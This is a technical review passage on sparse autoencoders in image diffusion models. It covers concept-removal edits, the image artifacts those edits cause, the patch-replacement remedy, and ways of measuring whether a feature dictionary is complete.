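An SAE trained without labels may divide "dog" among several features, none of which is active on every dog. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, used labels to prevent this. They started with a trained SAE, assigned each concept the feature with the highest difference score, and continued training with an extra term in the loss:

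assignment loss = −log σ(v)

Here v is the encoder's output for the assigned feature, before TopK, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss applies only when the concept is present, and it shrinks as v grows, so training makes the "dog" feature more active on pictures of dogs. Another term penalizes object features for being active together with style features.

After this training, the "flowers" feature had a difference score of 0.0404, compared with 0.0166 for the best feature before training. The edits could also be smaller, with an average γ of −6.6 instead of −21.3. In a new run of both methods on objects, removal rose from 87.2% with SAeUron to 94.7% with SAEmnesia, and the share of recognisable styles rose from 74.1% to 88.5%.

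Scores that use a classifier to check whether an object has been removed have a serious flaw, because they count an edit that ruins the picture as a success. If an edit turns a picture of a dog into a grey smear, the classifier no longer detects a dog.

### What the edits do to the picture

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for this kind of damage: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the SAE for SDXL Turbo by Surkov and colleagues, and G-SAE, a method with labelled features which Cassano and colleagues adapted from language models.

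They first recorded the activations at patches where the SAE detected the object, with and without the edit. At each method's median strength, between 19% and 84% of the edited values fell outside the range of the originals. Normal activations had lengths of around 100, while some edited ones reached 1,000. In the example above, the edit similarly increased an activation's length from 4 to 40. The later layers never received such inputs in training, so there is no reason to expect them to draw a lawn without the dog.

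A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, then checked the images for blobs that clash with the rest of the picture, large areas of flat colour, and ghostly silhouettes. It found these artifacts in 43% to 61% of edited images, compared with 2% of unedited images from Stable Diffusion and 1% from SDXL Turbo.

Qwen2-VL probably underestimated how often edited images contain artifacts. When 18 people judged a sample of 150 images, by majority vote they found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2-VL. They found none in the unedited images, while Qwen2-VL flagged 10% of them.

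The share of edited activations that fall outside the normal range doesn't fully predict the damage. G-SAE produced fewer artifacts than SAeUron, even though 99.5% of its edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, compared with 51.3% for SAeUron. The four methods compared differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, so Cassano and colleagues also tried an edit that uses only normal activations.

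### Using the SAE only to find the object

Their remedy, patch embedding replacement (PER), works in three stages at each denoising step:

1. Mark every image position where a feature for the object is more active than average.
2. Mark the neighbouring positions too.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with one copied from a random unmarked position in the same image.

In the example, PER might replace the dog patch (4, 0, 1) with a grass patch such as (0, 0, 4). The network has just produced that activation, so it is a normal one, although it may be in an unusual place. PER also doesn't require a search for the right edit strength.

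The table compares PER with the original edits, which use features to steer the activations. "Out of range" is the share of individual values that fall outside the original range after steering.

| SAE | Out of range | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, PER | Object removed, steering | Object removed, PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
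| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

In Stable Diffusion, PER removed objects about as often as steering did, or more often, with far fewer artifacts. In 1,183 judgments of paired images, people preferred PER's edit 74.8% of the time and SAEmnesia's own edit 3.6% of the time. They called both images bad 19.5% of the time, so PER often fails too.

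This is good evidence that many of these features detect their concepts correctly, because PER depends on them to find the object. But controlling a concept requires different things of a feature than detecting it. To detect a dog, the SAE's encoder only has to produce a number that is high on dogs and low elsewhere. To remove one, the decoder direction has to turn a dog patch into one that the later layers process as an ordinary patch without a dog. Such a patch would contain grass, sky or carpet, and subtracting "dog" doesn't add any of these.

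PER's results varied widely across objects. With SAeUron's features, it reduced artifacts from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. The rate fell only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs and stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute similar variation with SAEmnesia's features to how well the SAE detects each object. If the features for "dog" miss parts of the animal, PER will leave those parts in place and may copy them over other parts.

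In SDXL Turbo, neither edit had much effect on the target. The classifier failed to recognise the object in 13.9% of the images where steering should have removed it, but it also failed in 14.5% of those where the object should have stayed. The classifiers were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes these numbers unreliable. The choice of block may also matter, because the edits were in up.0.1, which mainly affects colour and texture.

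### How the object survives

Edits that are too strong cause artifacts, but in Stable Diffusion, weaker edits often left the object they were meant to remove visible. Several mechanisms can preserve the object.

One reason edits fail is that the object moves. In RIEBench, a deleted object sometimes reappeared in another part of the picture. Surkov and colleagues had edited only the region where the object originally appeared, so the prompt could still produce it elsewhere. SAeUron and PER are less prone to this because they check for active features again at each step, so they can follow an object to a new position.

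Traces of the object can also remain in neighbouring patches, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed information between positions. A patch of grass beside a dog, for example, may contain information about the dog. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches that SAeUron's features had marked, without their neighbours, the removal rate fell from 85.4% to 49.1%. The nearest unmarked patches are the most likely to contain traces of the object, and in a test with SAEmnesia's features, copying replacements from them removed the object 59.5% of the time, compared with 77.8% for random patches.

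Spreading doesn't explain the whole drop. With G-SAE's features, leaving out the neighbours made almost no difference (93.3% compared with 94.0%), even though those features are computed from activations in the same block of the same model. SAeUron's features probably also miss patches that belong to the object itself. But adding the neighbours to the patches marked by SAeUron's features reduced the share of images with a recognisable style from 98.0% to 86.6%.

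An edit to one block can fail because other blocks restore what it removed. SDXL Turbo feeds the prompt into 11 blocks, so if the prompt contains the word "dog", the other ten still receive it after one block is edited. The U-Net's skip connections also carry information past the edited block, which fits the earlier finding from causal tracing that many layers could each restore an attribute.

But changing one block can be enough for some concepts. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find the block in SDXL Turbo most closely associated with a concept. They suppressed the concept's features in recorded outputs of that block, then retrained the block to produce the corrected outputs by itself. Across four concepts, the success rate was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. A feature edit would produce the same corrected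 outputs, so well-chosen features in a well-chosen block can have a strong effect.

An edit can fail when a concept is split across several features and the edit suppresses only some of them. Nudity is an extreme case. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 743 exposed body parts in 4,703 images. SAeUron reduced this to 18, but had to suppress 205 features. With SAEmnesia, suppressing the best single feature left 47 exposed body parts, and suppressing two features left 9.

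SAEmnesia still damaged images when it edited one feature instead of two. It used a γ of −49 for the single feature and −600 for the pair. Cassano and colleagues found artifacts in 98% of the images from the single-feature edit. PER, which used the same feature to find the patches, left 27 body parts and reduced artifacts to 39.7%. Some of SAEmnesia's success at removing nudity therefore came from damaging the images.

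Most of these failures give researchers a reason to use stronger edits. If part of the dog remains in other features, patches or blocks, a large negative coefficient can still overwhelm it, but this pushes the activation outside its normal range.

### Can better features solve the problem?

An edit can also damage concepts that should stay, because different concepts often share features. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, found that when SAeUron removed dogs in cartoon style, it also damaged flowers in cartoon style. SAEmnesia's single feature per concept doesn't prevent this. Its labelled training separates objects from styles, but not from other objects. Cats and dogs had the same most active feature at ten denoising steps both before and after the training.

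Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of features. For each image, it averages the encoder's outputs over the positions, giving more weight to those whose cross-attention to the concept's words is high. It then scales the average to length 1, which gives a vector u. For two images i and j of the same concept, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ)]

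The sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when i and j have similar patterns and when i differs from images of other concepts. SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder, so that it can compute more complicated distinctions.

The clearest improvement was in removing one combination of object and style while keeping everything else. Style and object consistency measure how well the model preserves other combinations that share the target's style or object.

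| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

SAEParate had an advantage because its training labels identified the combinations it had to separate. SAeUron's SAE was trained without labels, and SAEmnesia wasn't designed for combinations. Even so, the result shows that much of the damage to other concepts comes from the dictionary and is avoidable. On single objects, SAEParate removed the target from 95.2% of images and kept other objects in 95.9%.

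SAEParate still multiplies features by negative numbers, so it may also push activations out of range. Kim and colleagues measured image quality with FID, and SAEParate scored about the same as SAEuron (64.0 compared with 62.2). They didn't count artifacts in the images they had removed an object from, where Cassano and colleagues found most of the damage. PER and SAEParate address different problems and could in principle be combined by using SAEParate's features to choose which patches to replace.

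Another defence is that careless reconstruction causes the damage. For SAeUron's object block, the reconstruction explained about 82% of the variance, so an edit that replaces the activation with its reconstruction loses the other 18%, including details unrelated to the object. Cywiński and Deja avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. The formula for SAeUron in *Look But Don't Touch* omits that step. If the experiments did too, some of the artifacts for SAeUron and SAEmnesia may come from lost detail.

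Losing the SAE's error can't be the general explanation, because G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE had artifact rates of 43% and 61% with edits that preserve it by adding a direction to the original activation. Preserving the error can also keep an object in the picture when the edit is meant to remove it. If the SAE failed to capture part of a dog, that part is in the error and returns to the picture with it.

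Smaller edits are a more promising way to avoid these failures. Cassano and colleagues reduced artifacts in their example images by using SAEmnesia with a γ of only −1 and only in the last 25 denoising steps. The best edits in D-Scope, which changed properties such as colour, also added vectors much shorter than a typical activation. Features may therefore be much more useful for adjusting things than for removing them.

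### Does a labelled feature explain the model?

Labels make features easier to use, but a feature trained to match the word "dog" may partly reflect the labels. This makes it harder to tell what the diffusion model learned by itself, which is what researchers want to know.

Only the SAE learns from the labels, so they don't change the diffusion model. If a labelled feature reliably controls dogs in the generated images, the model's later layers really do respond to that direction, but the model may not represent dogs as a single unit. SAeUron used 205 features for nudity, while SAEmnesia used two in the same model. The count depends on how researchers trained the SAE, so neither number shows how many parts the concept has inside the network.

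Labels can also be applied to the wrong part of an image. SAEmnesia takes its labels from the prompt and applies them to every position, so a patch of lawn in a picture of a dog counts as "dog" in training, and the resulting feature could partly represent the typical surroundings of dogs. SAEParate's attention weights reduce this problem, but its extra encoder layer, like a powerful classifier trained on activations, can combine clues that the diffusion model never combined. In tests on some of the benchmark's objects, the new loss raised removal from 58% to 84% with an ordinary encoder, and to 96% with the extra layer. Part of the separation between concepts may therefore come from the encoder's computation.

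El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, went further by fixing the whole list of concepts in advance. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 using a short list of attributes, such as hair colour, pose and location. They represented each attribute with ten numbers, which were the same in every prompt that mentioned it and zero in the others. They learned these numbers jointly with a decoder that rebuilds the text encoder's vectors for the prompt.

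Swapping brown hair for blond in this list changed the hair correctly in every one of more than 50 images, including combinations of hair, eyes and setting that weren't in the training prompts. The edits sometimes changed other parts of the image too. This shows that the prompt's vectors contain hair colour in a form that is easy to replace. But the experiment couldn't have revealed that the model divides people's appearance in some other way, because it was limited to features on the researchers' list.

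In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a scale from being present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Predicting a property from activations supports only a claim near the bottom of the scale, while claims near the top require intervening and measuring the effects. By this standard, using a labelled feature to remove dogs from images is better evidence than using it to detect them.

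The size of the edit also matters. Making an activation ten times its normal length shows how the network reacts to inputs it never normally receives, which may have little to do with how it generates dogs. Changes within the normal range would be more informative, especially if changing the labelled feature had a larger and more specific effect than equally large changes in other directions. Finding nearly the same direction in several SAEs trained without labels would also help, since the direction couldn't have come from the labels.

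## What would make a list of features complete?

No one has a full list of what a diffusion model represents, so researchers can't count the features they have missed. They judge completeness indirectly instead, and a set of features can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | What researchers compare | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Activations, and their reconstruction from the features | Whether the features mean anything |
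| Sufficiency | The model's output, and the output recovered from the features alone | What the model represents but doesn't need for this output |
| Additivity | The model's output, and the sum of the features' separate contributions | Whether the parts of the sum are meaningful |
| Coverage | A reference list of concepts, and the features that match them | Everything that isn't on the list |

The DCI completeness score used for GANs is something else again, since it measures how few coordinates each attribute depends on.

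### How reconstruction can miss a concept

Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, adds up errors over many patches, so a concept that appears in only a few has little effect on it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an SAE has learned nothing about wristwatches, which appear in 1 patch in 1,000. Take 1,000 patches whose activations all have a squared distance of 1 from the average activation, so the patch with the watch varies as much as any other. The SAE reconstructs 999 patches perfectly, but for the watch it returns only the average activation:

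explained variance = 1 − 1/1,000 = 0.999

Even a familiar concept can be this rare. On a 16 × 16 grid, an object that covers two patches and appears in one picture out of eight takes up 2 of every 2,048 patches, or about 1 in 1,000.

Missing ten such concepts, each in different patches, would lower explained variance to 0.99. Missing 260 would lower it to 0.74, which is about what the SAE for SDXL Turbo's up.0.1 block scored with 20 features kept. That score could result from missing hundreds of whole concepts or from a moderate error in every patch.

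Rare concepts are also harder to learn. For a feature that doesn't interact with others, the average training update to its decoder direction is proportional to how often the feature is active, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). If two such features have equally wrong directions, one active in 1 patch in 1,000 gets an average correction 100 times smaller than one active in 1 patch in 10. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs to represent rare concepts better.

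Common concepts with small effects on the activations can disappear from the score too, as "grass" did in the example of an SAE with four features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few entries of the activations are extremely large, so that most of the variance lies along one direction. If that direction has a share m of the variance, then

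unexplained share = m · (unexplained share along it) + (1 − m) · (unexplained share elsewhere)

If m is 0.999 and an SAE reconstructs the main direction perfectly, it could miss a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99.97% of the total. The SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B were close to this, explaining 99.96% of the total variance but missing 33% of the variance outside the main direction. FLUX has a milder form of the problem, with most of its variation along a few dozen directions.

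Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error in the other directions by about a third. Reporting explained variance separately for those directions would also show this error, but it wouldn't help with the wristwatch, which is missing because it is rare.

### Can the output be recovered from the features?

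A better test of whether something important is missing is to see what the model can still do with only the features. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) developed such a test for classifiers in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a layer's activations with concept scores, which are the dot products of the activations with each concept's direction, and set scores below a threshold to zero. They trained a small network to convert the scores back into activations, which the classifier's later layers then used to predict the class.

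completeness score = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (normal accuracy − chance accuracy)

The accuracy from concepts is the highest that any such conversion can achieve, and researchers estimate it by training one. If a classifier is normally 90% accurate, 70% accurate from the concepts, and 10% accurate by guessing, the completeness score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues used an example based on the logical operation XOR to show how much one missing concept can matter. The input is a series of coin flips, recorded as zeros and ones, and the model outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd. Each flip is one concept. With all the flips, we can always work out the output, so the score is 1. With one flip missing, accuracy falls to chance, because that flip is equally likely to make the total odd or even, and the score is 0. A list with 99 of the 100 concepts would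 therefore score 99% on coverage but 0% on sufficiency.

No single flip in this example predicts the output either, so a method that tests concepts one at a time could reject all of them. Even when such a method finds related concepts, it may miss the most important one, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. They suggest using a low completeness score as a signal to look for more concepts.

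A list of concepts can get a high completeness score without including everything the network represents. For example, a classifier that only distinguishes cats from dogs may also represent grass, but a list without grass can get a perfect score if the classifier doesn't need it. A list can also score highly when its concepts don't make sense to people. Yeh and colleagues note that this may mean the network bases its decisions on something hard to explain.

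### From reconstruction error to output error

Good reconstruction does guarantee some sufficiency, under certain conditions. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved a bound that covers SAEs, principal component analysis and several other methods. They split a model into early layers h, which turn an input x into an activation, and later layers g, which turn the activation into an output. An encoder E extracts the features and a decoder D rebuilds the activation. They then defined three errors, each a root mean square over many inputs:

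- The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between the activation h(x) and its reconstruction D(E(h(x))).
- The fidelity error, FE, is the distance between the model's normal output and its output when g receives the reconstruction.
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest error with which any function at all could recover the normal output from the features.

The theorem is

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

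It assumes that these errors are finite and that g is Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a constant L such that, for any two activations z and z′,

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

The later layers can enlarge a difference between two activations by at most a factor of L. The proof applies this bound to each activation and its reconstruction, then squares both sides, averages over the inputs and takes the square root. This gives FE ≤ L · RE. The error of the best possible way to recover the output from the features can't exceed FE, because decoding the features and running the later layers is one such way. If the reconstruction is perfect, all three errors are zero, even without the Lipschitz assumption.

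Explained variance looks less reassuring when converted to RE, which equals √(1 − explained variance) times the typical distance of an activation from the average. An explained variance of 0.99 still leaves an error a tenth as large as that distance.

The bound also can't prove that the features miss anything important. A small reconstruction error limits how incomplete they can be, but a large one may consist of information that the later layers ignore. Kůr and colleagues found evidence of this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it after the last group of convolutional layers. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the final layer was not very sensitive. At the earlier point, errors at different image positions also partly cancelled when the classifier averaged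 over them.

In a diffusion model, the bound would probably be too loose to be useful. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid L for the whole series. If 20 layers could each stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 3,300, although the real stretch might be far smaller. The theorem also concerns average errors, so a missing wristwatch feature may hardly affect RE or FE over ordinary images. Researchers could apply the theorem to pictures of watches alone, but only if they already suspected that feature was missing.

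### Testing sufficiency in an image generator

A diffusion model has no class label to predict, so the completeness score needs another output to compare. The model outputs predicted noise at each denoising step and an image at the end. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar test for language models, replacing activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting text.

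For an image generator, the test could work as follows:

1. Generate an image normally, and save the noisy image at every step.
2. Give the network the same noisy images again, but replace one block's activations with their reconstructions. Compare the predicted noise with the original prediction at each step.
3. Generate a whole new image with the replacement at every step, from the same starting noise and prompt. If the sampler adds fresh noise, reuse that too. Compare the finished images.

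To turn the comparison of predictions into a score like that of Yeh and colleagues, we need an equivalent of guessing. One option is to replace the block's activations with their average:

sufficiency = 1 − ‖ε_rec − ε‖² / ‖ε_avg − ε‖²

Here ε is the normal prediction, ε_rec is the prediction from the reconstruction, ε_avg is the prediction from the average activation, and both squared distances are averaged over many images. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't change the prediction, and 0 means it is no better than the average activation. The score corresponds to the fidelity error. A poor decoder could lower the score even if the features contained all the necessary information.

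The second step of the test gives the network the saved noisy images, which isolates the error from each denoising step, while the third generates a whole image and so includes the effects of earlier errors. *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) draws a similar distinction between modular and cumulative error. An SAE that covers several denoising steps can look better than it is if it receives the true activations from other steps. Yeung and colleagues avoided this by reconstructing each whole trajectory from the features, without the true activations at other steps.

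Pixel differences between images can be a misleading measure of lost concepts. A small error early in generation could turn a dog to face the other way, which changes many pixels without losing a concept, while losing a wristwatch could leave nearly all the pixels unchanged. It would therefore help to check separately whether the objects in the prompt still appear, and to include prompts for rare objects. Another useful control would be to add random errors as large as the SAE's. If these did less damage, the SAE would be losing something the model relies on.

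Surkov and colleagues made this kind of image comparison for SDXL Turbo, measuring both LPIPS and the change in each pixel's colour on a scale from 0 to 765. For the down.2.1 block with 20 features kept, the average change was 56 and the median was 29, so some pixels changed much more than most. The test was relatively easy because it used a single step and no guidance.

### How guidance and repeated steps magnify errors

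At strength w, guidance combines the errors of the prompted and unprompted predictions just as it combines the predictions themselves, as Luo, Yao and Li (2026) set out in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*:

guided error = w · e_cond + (1 − w) · e_uncond

Here e_cond is the prediction error with the prompt and e_uncond is the prediction error without it. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the guided error is 7.5 · e_cond − 6.5 · e_uncond. The table shows what this does to errors of size 1.

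| Errors in the two predictions | Size of the guided error |
|---|---|
| The same in both | 1 |
| Only in the prediction with the prompt | 7.5 |
| Equal in size, at right angles | 9.9 |
| Equal in size, in opposite directions | 14 |

The 14-fold increase is the worst case for errors of equal size. An SAE's errors may be fairly similar in the two passes, because both start from the same noisy image, and similar errors mostly cancel. But a concept that comes from the prompt may be active only in the pass with the prompt. If the SAE has no feature for that concept, the resulting error in the prediction won't cancel. Guidance will multiply it by 7.5, and this kind of error matters most to someone who wants the picture to follow the prompt.

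Luo and colleagues also found that some errors move individual samples without changing how common each kind of image is. Similarly, if cars enter and leave every stretch of a ring road at the same rate, the density of traffic stays the same even though every car is moving. But if the cars were spread out differently and drove at the same speeds as before, some stretches would fill up.

Guidance changes the distribution of samples, so errors that were harmless in each prediction alone can distort the results. In a simple mathematical model, Luo and colleagues proved that such errors can account for most of the distortion at high guidance strengths. *What does guidance do?* (2024) likewise attributes out-of-distribution samples under strong guidance to amplified errors. A reconstruction that works well without guidance should therefore be tested again at the guidance strength people use.

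Errors can also build up from step to step, because each step starts from the noisy image that the previous one produced. Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025), in *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, worked this out for DDIM sampling. They were interested in models that save computation by rounding numbers or reusing old activations, but an SAE's reconstruction also introduces an error at every step. If δₜ is the difference between the altered and normal noisy images at step t, then

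δₜ₋₁ ≈ (Aₜ + BₜJₜ) · δₜ + Bₜ · eₜ

Here eₜ is the new error in the predicted noise, and the Jacobian Jₜ describes how the prediction responds to small changes in the noisy image. Aₜ and Bₜ are fixed numbers from the DDIM formula. The first term carries the old difference forward and the second adds a new one.

Suppose each of 50 steps adds an error of size 1, always in the same direction. If the difference from earlier steps carries over unchanged, the final difference is 50. If it grows by 5% per step, the final difference is about 209. If it shrinks by 10% per step, the final difference is about 10.

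Zhong and colleagues found that, in a model trained on small photographs, the largest possible growth factor for errors was above 1 at every step. That factor applies to errors in the fastest-growing direction, and other errors may grow more slowly or shrink. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) gives a related bound on how far two samplers can drift apart from the same starting noise. Neither result shows how quickly an SAE's errors grow in practice. Researchers can measure that only by running the replacement through the whole process.

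### Do the features' contributions add up?

Sufficiency treats the features as a group. Someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed needs the contributions to add up to the output. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, achieved this for classifiers whose last hidden layer is followed only by linear operations. They split that layer's activation a into one part for each concept and a leftover part that belongs to none of them. If w is the list of weights for a class, its score, apart from a constant, is

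a · w = a₁ · w + a₂ · w + … + a_leftover · w

For example, a "police van" score of 10 might consist of 4 from the windows, 3 from the blue lights and 3 from the leftover.

The sum is exact no matter how much is left over, so additivity alone doesn't show that the named concepts explain the decision. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore added a completeness score, the share of the weight vector's squared length that lies within the concepts. In their police van example, they chose enough concepts to bring the score to 0.5. The contributions would also add up for many arbitrary ways of splitting the activation, including ones that mean nothing to people.

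In a diffusion model, an SAE's features add up to the activation once we include the constant offset and the reconstruction error. But the later layers are not linear, so the features' effects on the image need not add up. Suppose some part of the output is the product of a "dog" coefficient and a "red" coefficient, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so each seems to contribute 1, for a total of 2. Adding either feature alone to an empty activation gives 0, for a total of 0. Neither method gives the right total, even though both features are real and none are missing.

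Kůr and colleagues proved that these two methods, and a third based on gradients, agree and add up exactly when the decoder and the later layers together compute a linear function plus a constant. Even then, the total is the reconstructed model's output, which differs from the original output by the fidelity error. For other networks, they bounded the error using how sharply the output curves, but in their tests with a nonlinear decoder the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error. If feature effects in a diffusion model don't add up, the reason may therefore be that features interact rather than that some are missing.

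### Comparing the features with a list of concepts

Coverage is the easiest measure to understand:

coverage = concepts on the list with a matching feature / concepts on the list

Researchers can label images by hand and check how well each feature's activity agrees with the labels. The result depends on what counts as a match, and a large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), matching scores rose with dictionary size even for untrained sparse autoencoders, so the method subtracts the score of an untrained one. Label errors and how often each concept appeared also affected the results.

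The list itself is a bigger problem. Suppose people write down 100 concepts and find features for 95 of them. Coverage is 95% whether the model represents 100 things or 100,000, because a feature that nobody thought of is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A longer list helps only with concepts that a person or labelling system can name. Yeh and colleagues warn that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that pushing explanations towards known concepts can make a model look more interpretable than it is.

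Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they had the full list. Three of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. This is direct evidence that reconstruction and coverage can differ widely. It doesn't measure coverage for a real diffusion model, whose features may be arranged quite differently.

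An SAE trained without labels can still find something that wasn't on anyone's list, much as people recognised the GAN unit for letterbox stripes. But people can recognise such a feature only if the search has already isolated it. A concept missing from both the dictionary and the list may leave a trace in the reconstruction error, mixed with everything else the SAE failed to rebuild.

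## How complete are the lists found so far?

No list of features for a diffusion model comes with a reliable estimate of what share of the model's concepts it contains. Researchers usually report how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but this measure can be misleading. In a survey of 150 dictionaries, one had an almost perfect score even though it used hardly any of its features.

### Dictionaries that are mostly unused

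Xu and colleagues trained SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They combined five layers of each model with three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. The three types were TopK SAEs; L1 SAEs, which penalise the sum of the coefficients; and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Every dictionary had 18,432 features.

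They counted a feature as in use if it was active at least once in the last 256,000 training activations. They also sampled 184 features from each dictionary and checked how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 generated images, enough examples for a person to interpret the feature. The table shows some of the TopK results. The starting offset is the initial value of b, the vector that the SAE subtracts from each activation before encoding it.

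| Model and layer | Starting offset | Explained variance | Features in use | Sampled features with enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 2 | zero | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 2 | average activation | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 26 | zero | 0.9428 | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, layer 26 | average activation | 0.9450 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
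| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | zero | 0.9956 | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | average activation | 0.9958 | 35.0% | 18.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, layer 2 | geometric median | 0.9958 | 97.9% | 47.3% |

In the first row, only about 280 of the 18,432 features were in use, and just one of the 184 sampled features had enough examples. The SAE kept 64 features at each image position, so on average almost a quarter of the features in use were active at once.

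The way Xu and colleagues calculated explained variance may account for part of the high score. They computed a single variance over the numbers in all the activations, so differences between the entries of an activation count as variation even if each entry has the same value in every activation. Suppose one of the 1,152 entries is always 1,000, while the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0.999 with this method and 0 with the usual formula. The survey's scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the percentages for SDXL Turbo.

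A large average activation also causes features to die, as Simon and colleagues found in other kinds of networks. The remedy is to center the activations by starting the offset at their average or at their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Centering increased the number of features in use in every matched comparison that Xu and colleagues made. It hardly changed explained variance for TopK SAEs, so someone looking only at that score would have missed the difference.

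Even after centering, over 92% of the features in layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt remained unused. The activations may vary mostly along a few directions, which is the less common cause of dead features. Simon and colleagues saw this in the early layers of several vision and protein models. The remedy is whitening, but none of the survey's five ways of preparing the activations included it, so this explanation is untested for Nitro-1-PixArt.

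Choosing the dictionary with the highest explained variance could give a worse list of features. In all 30 matched pairs, the dictionary for layer 26 had lower explained variance than the one for layer 2, but more of its features were in use.

A dictionary with every feature in use can still be incomplete, since thousands of its features may describe common things in slightly different ways. The test for enough examples also excludes features for rare concepts, because a feature must be active in at least 6.4% of the images to pass. A good wristwatch feature that was active in one image out of 100 would fail. When Xu and colleagues used 10,000 images and still required 64 examples, 41.3% of the features in the 30 dictionaries for layer 14 passed. The number that passed ranged from 373 to 18,298 per dictionary.

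Work on ESM3, a protein model, provides more direct evidence that unused features mean missing concepts. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological properties had a closely matching feature. With 8,192 features, an ordinary SAE matched 73 and a centered one matched 127. A centered SAE with a quarter as many features (2,048) still matched 100. But even the best SAE missed 60 properties. Xu and colleagues did not make a similar count for their image generators.

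### Dictionaries for CLIP image vectors

Some image generators, such as Kandinsky 2.2, can start from a CLIP vector that describes a whole picture. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on these vectors to edit Kandinsky 2.2's images. A second run later that year used a larger, more varied set of images.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.4 million | 5 million |
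| Features in the dictionary | 163,840 | 81,920 |
| Features ever active | about 58,000 (35%) | 60,620 (74%) |
| Average number active per image | not reported | about 60 |
| Explained variance | 88% | 65% |

Both runs ended up with about 60,000 live features, but this doesn't mean that CLIP represents 60,000 concepts. Several features could stand for different kinds of cat, for example, and the second run grouped similar features so that people could edit them as one.

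The drop from 88% to 65% doesn't show that the second dictionary is less complete, because the more varied images are probably harder to reconstruct and the first run may have used more features per image. A reader commenting on *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* pointed out that explained variance is meaningful only if we know how many features are active.

The first dictionary did not capture everything that affects the images. Images that Daujotas generated from its reconstructed vectors lost some of their aesthetic qualities, so the editing tool adds the reconstruction error back, as SAeUron does.

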